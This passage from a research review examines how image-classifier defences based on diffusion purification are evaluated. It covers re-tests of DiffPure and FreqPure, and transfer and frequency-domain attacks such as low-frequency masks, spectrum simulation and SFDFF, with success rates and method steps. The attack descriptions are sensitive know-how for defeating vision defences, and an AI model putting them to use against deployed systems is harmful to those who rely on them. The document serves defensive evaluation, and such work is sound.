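Wang and his co-authors found that adding a purifier did not improve the accuracy of two adversarially trained classifiers, TRADES (2019) and AWP (2020), under the strongest attack on each purifier. AWP alone kept 60.0% accuracy. Its average fell to 51.75% with DiffPure, 58.26% with GDMP and 56.48% with LM. With DiffPure, only 35.15% of pictures were classified correctly in all ten runs. TRADES, which kept 53.1% alone, did not improve with any of the three purifiers. The purifier seems to move pictures away from the kind of input these classifiers had learned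 to handle, and its randomness adds further failures.

### How developers of purifiers have responded

Several groups that build purifiers have accepted the criticism of earlier tests. In *ADBM* (2024), Li, Sun and colleagues first re-tested DiffPure with checkpointed gradients and many random draws, and measured 45.83% robust accuracy with 100 reconstruction steps. They then proposed their own purifier, which uses a diffusion model designed for purification, whereas DiffPure uses one designed to generate images.

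Liu and colleagues go further in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) by giving the attacker the random noise as well as the model, which turns the purifier into a fixed function. They conclude that diffusion purifiers mainly use randomness to evade the attack and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. They propose including adversarial perturbations in the diffusion model's training, but this gives up part of purification's original appeal, which was that it needed only clean images.

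Their own test of DiffPure shows that such work can still overstate robustness. They reported 62.11% with what they described as full gradients, 14 points above the result of Kassis and his co-authors, who attribute the difference to mismatches in the checkpointing code.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) uses a deterministic purifier, and in its white-box test the attacker knows even the seed of the random number generator. Resubmitting the same image doesn't help the attacker, because the result is always the same. However, the attack uses BPDA, with up to 200 steps to compensate for the approximate gradient, so the claimed robustness still needs an exact-gradient test.

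Better testing practice is spreading. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which studies purifiers for web pages that software agents view as images, passes exact gradients through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. It also checks the strength of the attack. Extending the attack to 180 iterations, with one extra restart, lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack on the second had not converged. At a budget of 128/255, enough to turn any picture almost uniformly grey, the two purifiers still scored 30% and 35%. A fully effective attack should probably have lowered accuracy further, although only ten pages were tested at that budget.

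### What the re-tests imply for FreqPure and MANI-Pure

*DiffHammer* tested DiffPure, GDMP and LM. *DiffBreak* tested DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion. Du and her co-authors tested DiffPure and the DDPM and energy-based purifiers. None of these studies measured how much robustness FreqPure's amplitude and phase corrections add against an exact-gradient attack.

These tests show which parts of the published FreqPure result are most open to doubt. Its 59.39% accuracy under PGD was measured with a surrogate gradient. For DiffPure, switching from the surrogate to the exact gradient barely lowered accuracy in one comparison but lowered it by nine points in another. A nine-point drop would take FreqPure to about 50%, but its frequency steps could make the surrogate more or less accurate, so the drop could be smaller or larger.

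The DiffPure baseline in that comparison also needs checking. Pei and colleagues list its accuracy under PGD as 56.84%, while *DiffBreak* cites 48.28% from Lee and Kim's test. Both papers give the same clean accuracy, 90.07%. If the lower figure applies to the same settings, FreqPure's lead over DiffPure would be 11 points instead of 2.55.

An exact test of FreqPure would have to compute gradients through two paths from the input, as with GDMP, because the input's low-frequency amplitudes and phases also enter at every step. Code that treats these values as constants would miss part of the gradient. This may matter less than it did for GDMP, because on CIFAR-10 the values cover only a few frequency components and the calculation involves no second derivatives. MANI-Pure adds another path because it computes its noise strength from the input.

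Repeated runs could affect FreqPure differently from DiffPure. Every FreqPure run receives the same low-frequency amplitudes and similar low-frequency phases, so its outputs may vary less. That would narrow the gap between results from one run and from ten, but it would also give the attacker more consistent gradients, because a change that works in one run would be more likely to work in the next. To see which effect is larger, one could purify each saved adversarial image ten times and report the average accuracy, the majority-vote accuracy and the share of images classified correctly in all ten runs. This would take far less compute than repeating the attack.

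## Transfer attacks and attacks designed in the frequency domain

An exact gradient through a purifier takes a lot of computation, and small coding mistakes can make it wrong. A transfer test avoids both problems by computing the adversarial images on a substitute system. Some transfer attacks are designed to select or vary the frequencies of the perturbation, so they are a natural test for defences that filter by frequency.

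### Choosing the substitute

The tester runs an attack such as PGD or MI-FGSM on the substitute, saves the altered pictures, passes them through the target's filter and classifier, and counts the wrong labels. The share of wrong labels is the attack's success rate. There are three common choices of substitute:

- The target's own classifier without its defence. This is the oblivious attack of the earlier sections. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, call it a grey-box attack.
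- A different classifier without a defence. Sharma and colleagues call this a black-box attack. The attacker has neither the target's weights nor its filter.
- A classifier behind a similar defence. The attacker guesses what kind of filter the target uses, builds one, and optimises through both parts.

The success of an attack can depend heavily on which network is used to compute the perturbations. Sharma and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry's group at 8/255. The success rate was 54.6% with perturbations computed on the network itself, 38.1% with those from another adversarially trained network of the same design, and 14.4% with those from an ordinarily trained one. The target already mislabels 12.9% of clean pictures, so the ordinary substitute caused almost no additional errors, and a tester who had used only that substitute would have thought the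 network nearly immune.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* avoids counting such errors as successes by using only pictures that every compared system labels correctly before the attack. It also divides transfer success by white-box success, to account for targets that are hard to attack by any method. For the ordinary substitute above, this ratio is 14.4/54.6, or 0.26. Subtracting the 12.9% from both figures lowers the ratio to 0.04.

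The same paper recommends a budget of 4/255 for attacks that accept any wrong label. Many transfer studies use 16/255, which may damage an image enough to confuse any classifier, even if the substitute and target models share no weakness. Most of the studies of frequency-based attacks discussed below use 16/255.

### Low-frequency perturbations

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted the search for adversarial images to coarse changes. They applied a cosine transform to the whole image and let the attack change only the lowest frequencies in each direction. If the attack is limited to the lowest eighth in both directions, it can change 1/64 of the coefficients.

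Guo and colleagues mainly used low-frequency noise in query attacks, where the attacker sends pictures to the target and sees only the labels it returns. One of these, the boundary attack, starts from a noisy picture that the target already mislabels and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping each step only if the label stays wrong. With low-frequency steps, it needed a median of about 1,000 queries on ImageNet, a quarter of the usual number. They report that the method also gets past JPEG compression and a reduction in the number of brightness levels, even when the attacker knows neither the model nor the defence. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a later query attack, also draws its random noise from a low-frequency space.

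In a white-box experiment, Guo and colleagues found that an attack restricted to low frequencies needed only a modestly larger perturbation. They ran the C&W attack on ImageNet pictures with all 150,528 frequency coefficients available, then with only the lowest 2,352. Both versions succeeded on every picture. The mean squared change was 2.5 times as large in the restricted attack, so the perturbation was typically about 1.6 times as long. If the classifier's gradient were spread evenly over the spectrum, the perturbation would have had to be about eight times as long (√64, because the attack used 1/64 of the coefficients). The network must therefore be much more sensitive to coarse changes than an even spread would imply. With only 147 coefficients, the attack still succeeded on 56% of pictures.

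Sharma and colleagues then asked whether the advantage came from the low frequencies or simply from the smaller search space. They ran MI-FGSM on ImageNet pictures with a mask on the perturbation's cosine coefficients, which kept the lowest, the middle, the highest or a random selection. Each mask kept the same number, for example 18.3% of the total. Their targets were the four best input filters from the 2017 NIPS competition, each in front of an adversarially trained network:

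- the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues;
- random resizing and padding;
- a combination of shearing, shifting, zooming and rotation;
- median smoothing.

The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks in every setting, so the smaller search space can't explain the advantage. In the grey-box test it also beat the unrestricted attack by a wide margin. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often against the guided denoiser as against the same network with no filter, even though the attacker had not used any information about the denoiser. A likely reason is that Liao and colleagues had trained the denoiser on perturbations from ordinary attacks, and few of those perturbations were coarse.

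However, low-frequency attacks aren't stronger in general. The mask gave no advantage when neither the substitute nor the target had a defence. On CIFAR-10, keeping only the lowest 8 × 8 coefficients lowered white-box success from 54.6% to 37.0%. Sharma and colleagues also found that low-frequency perturbations are visible at 16/255, although they rarely change how a person would label the image.

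The ImageNet result suggests that dual-domain defences may be vulnerable when their filters preserve the coarse part of the picture, as wavelet thresholds and FreqPure do. An attacker could try a low-frequency mask without knowing the details of either system.

### Randomly rescaling the spectrum

*Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents the spectrum simulation attack, which randomly changes the picture's spectrum while computing the gradient, so that the perturbation depends less on the frequencies one particular network uses. The attack does not confine the perturbation to a frequency band.

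Long and colleagues first measured the gradient of the loss with respect to each cosine coefficient, and found that the pattern differs clearly between networks. To imitate this variety with a single substitute, they transform the picture before each gradient computation:

T(x) = IDCT( DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M )

Here DCT and IDCT are the cosine transform and its inverse, ξ is random pixel noise, and M holds a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 for each coefficient. Ignoring the noise, a coefficient of 40 becomes a value between 20 and 60. The attack averages the gradients from 20 such versions of the image and takes an ordinary step along the sign of the average.

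A linear frequency filter also multiplies coefficients by factors, so the attack is in effect optimised against many mild random filters. These do not include filters that delete a band completely, because none of the attack's factors is close to zero.

The table shows success rates in per cent at 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. The baseline, TI-DIM, is MI-FGSM with random resizing and averaging over shifted copies of the picture. The attacker computed the adversarial images either on Inception v3 alone or on four ordinary networks together. NRP is the purifier that Naseer and colleagues compared with super-resolution.

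| Defence | One network, TI-DIM | One network, with spectrum step | Four networks, TI-DIM | Four networks, with spectrum step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | 36.0 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 94.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 30.2 | 70.1 | 73.9 | 93.1 |
| JPEG compression | 56.7 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 95.8 |
| NRP | 22.0 | 56.0 | 43.1 | 83.5 |

With a single substitute model, the spectrum step about doubled the success rate against most of these defences. The 20 gradients it uses per step probably don't explain the whole gain, because variance tuning, another attack in the same comparison, also averages over 20 samples and reached only 53.9% against the guided denoiser and 36.1% against NRP. Working in the frequency domain also helps. When Long and colleagues applied the random factors directly to the pixels, average success with Inception v3 as the substitute fell by 15 points.

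### Mixing features in two domains (SFDFF, 2026)

Some attacks also combine the spatial and frequency domains. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a targeted one, SFDFF, in *A Highly Transferable Adversarial Example Generation Method via Spatial-Frequency Dual-Domain Feature Fusion*. Targeted perturbations transfer less easily than untargeted ones.

In each round, SFDFF alters the current adversarial picture before computing the gradient:

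1. It takes the cosine transform and picks a random 8 × 8 block of coefficients in each colour channel.
2. It mixes that block with the same block from a clean picture, F′ = αF + (1 − α)F_clean. The clean picture may be the original or another one from the same batch.
3. It returns to pixels and mixes in random noise with the average brightness and contrast of a randomly chosen clean picture.
4. Inside the substitute network, it mixes some of the deeper features with stored features of clean pictures, channel by channel.

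The clean content pulls the network towards other labels, so the perturbation has to become strong enough to overcome it. A new loss function then raises the target label's score, lowers the scores of the closest competing labels, and keeps the gradient from vanishing once the network is confident. The "spatial domain" in the title refers mainly to step 4, which works on the network's internal features rather than on pixels.

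The main claim is a gain of 2.5 points over the previous best method when images made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 are used to attack LeViT, a vision transformer. The table shows the percentage success rate against LeViT for images made on each of the three substitute models tested. TFM+NCE and FTM are earlier attacks that mix features only inside the network.

| Substitute | SFDFF | TFM+NCE | FTM |
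|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 79.2 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.1 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 41.1 |

SFDFF leads only with the adversarially trained substitute, and even then its average over five transformers and the substitute itself is 63.9%, against 64.0% for TFM+NCE. The choice of substitute matters much more than the choice of attack. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with the adversarially trained one raises SFDFF's success against LeViT by 28 points, although the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was trained only on very small perturbations, with an l2 norm of at most 0.1.

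The frequency step contributes little. In an ablation over nine target networks, average success was 58.3% with only the feature mixing of step 4, 58.7% with the frequency mixing added, and 64.3% with the new loss added instead. All the components together reached 65.5%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the loss, which does not involve frequency.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not test SFDFF against any input filter or purifier. They found that deleting up to 80% of the high-frequency part of the perturbation changed average success by less than one percentage point, and they take this as evidence that the attack would still work after frequency-domain purification. But they made the deletion during the mixing step, while the attack was still running and could compensate, whereas a defence would filter the finished image. Success also depends heavily on the perturbation budget,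 averaging 63.5% over 16 networks at 16/255 and 37.5% at 8/255.

### Purifying attacks on amplitude and phase

Amerehi and Healy tested the defender's side of the same question, namely whether a diffusion purifier that removes pixel perturbations also removes changes made directly to the spectrum. Their attack can multiply each Fourier amplitude by a factor, add an angle to each phase, add a value to each pixel, or do all three. It searches for up to 1,000 iterations for a change that raises the classifier's loss, with a penalty on the l2 distance from the original, so there is no fixed budget. (The printed loss has the wrong sign on the classification term. Minimising it would make the classifier more accurate, and the results show that the attack did the opposite.)

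The purifier is a DiffPure-type model with a noise level of t* = 0.15 and no frequency guidance. Amerehi and Healy used three random samples of 512 ImageNet pictures and three classifiers: ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B, and Swin-B, a transformer that processes the picture in local windows. The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The last column shows how much the attack still lowers accuracy after purification.

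| Classifier | Attacked part | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, purified | Clean, purified | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 1.17 | 64.29 | 70.08 | 5.79 |
| ResNet-50 | Amplitude | 12.96 | 67.06 | 70.08 | 3.02 |
| ResNet-50 | Phase | 12.73 | 67.02 | 70.12 | 3.10 |
| ViT-B | Pixels | 0.16 | 74.54 | 75.98 | 1.44 |
| ViT-B | Amplitude | 1.89 | 74.71 | 75.98 | 1.27 |
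| ViT-B | Phase | 1.92 | 75.03 | 75.94 | 0.91 |
| Swin-B | Pixels | 0.07 | 77.31 | 78.84 | 1.53 |
| Swin-B | Amplitude | 0.00 | 77.34 | 78.81 | 1.47 |
| Swin-B | Phase | 0.00 | 77.41 | 78.84 | 1.43 |

Purification removed nearly all the damage the attacks caused, and spectral attacks were no harder for it to counter than pixel attacks. Attacking all three parts at once made almost no difference, leaving ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 64.26%.

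The study doesn't measure accuracy by frequency band, so differences between classifiers give only indirect evidence of which frequencies are hardest to purify. The largest remaining loss of accuracy was on ResNet-50, where the distortion was mainly at high frequencies. The two transformers, with distortion at middle to low frequencies, lost at most 1.6 points. If low-frequency perturbations were generally harder to purify, one would expect the transformers to have lost more, but the classifiers and probably the sizes of the perturbations also differed.

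The attack was oblivious, because its loss includes the classifier but not the purifier. This also makes the comparison with adversarial training uneven. Amerehi and Healy report an average of 66.21% for purification with ResNet-50, against 39.53% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. If, as seems likely, they computed the attacks on the adversarially trained network using that network itself, it faced a white-box attack while the purifier faced only an oblivious one.

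The low-frequency attack in *TARO* did take the purifier into account, and it reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy. It also used a different dataset and different perturbation limits, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Transfer from one purifier to another

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests a case between these extremes, in which the attacker knows that the target uses a purifier but not which one. The attack is PGD with EOT through a purifier based on DDIM, a faster way of running a diffusion model that allows ordinary backpropagation. The resulting images are then run through eight other defences: mean filtering, Gaussian noise with filtering, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure and Sun and colleagues' purifier with sample-specific noise. At 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

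Every test used the same classifier behind the purifier, to isolate the purifier's effect. The attacker therefore knew the classifier exactly, and attacks would probably succeed less often against an unknown one. The average also includes three simple filters, so it doesn't show how well the attacks worked against each diffusion purifier. Even so, an operator should not expect much protection from keeping the choice of purifier secret. Switching at random between purifiers would fail for the same reason if they share weaknesses.

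None of these eight defences is dual-domain, and neither are the filters that Sharma's and Long's groups attacked. The published evidence on dual-domain defences is narrower:

- For pixel deflection and the 2019 super-resolution defence, the main results come from grey-box transfer, with the target's own bare classifier as the substitute. The attacks on FDR appear to be of the same kind.
- The Trans-Defense paper contains no transfer attack.
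- For FreqPure and *MANI-Pure*, the main results come from attacks meant to account for the purifier. The comparison of purifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* includes neither.

### Why a transfer test cannot replace an adaptive one

A transfer attack tries one perturbation per image, chosen to fool the substitute model. If it fails, the many other perturbations within the budget remain untested, so the gap that Uesato and colleagues call obscurity may be large. A successful attack is more informative because it proves that the defence has a weakness, however the attacker found the perturbation.

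The guided denoiser's apparent strength depends heavily on the attack. In tests by Long and colleagues, TI-DIM from a single network succeeded on 36.0% of pictures, while the best version of their own attack, with four substitute networks, succeeded on 96.3%. The denoiser was the same in both tests, so the lower figure mainly reflected the weakness of TI-DIM. Athalye and Carlini's attack through the denoiser had already reduced its accuracy to 0% at a quarter of the perturbation budget. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) likewise identifies attacks that pass gradients through the whole denoising chain as the ones that break diffusion purifiers.

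Transfer tests are still useful for checking a white-box result. FreqPure, for example, kept 59.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a surrogate gradient. A tester could run PGD at 8/255 through a plain diffusion purifier and the same classifier, then pass the perturbed images through FreqPure. If accuracy fell below 59.39%, the white-box attack must have missed some effective perturbations. A higher accuracy would be weak evidence of robustness, because the plain purifier lacks FreqPure's frequency corrections, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that perturbations from weak purifiers transfer poorly to stronger ones.
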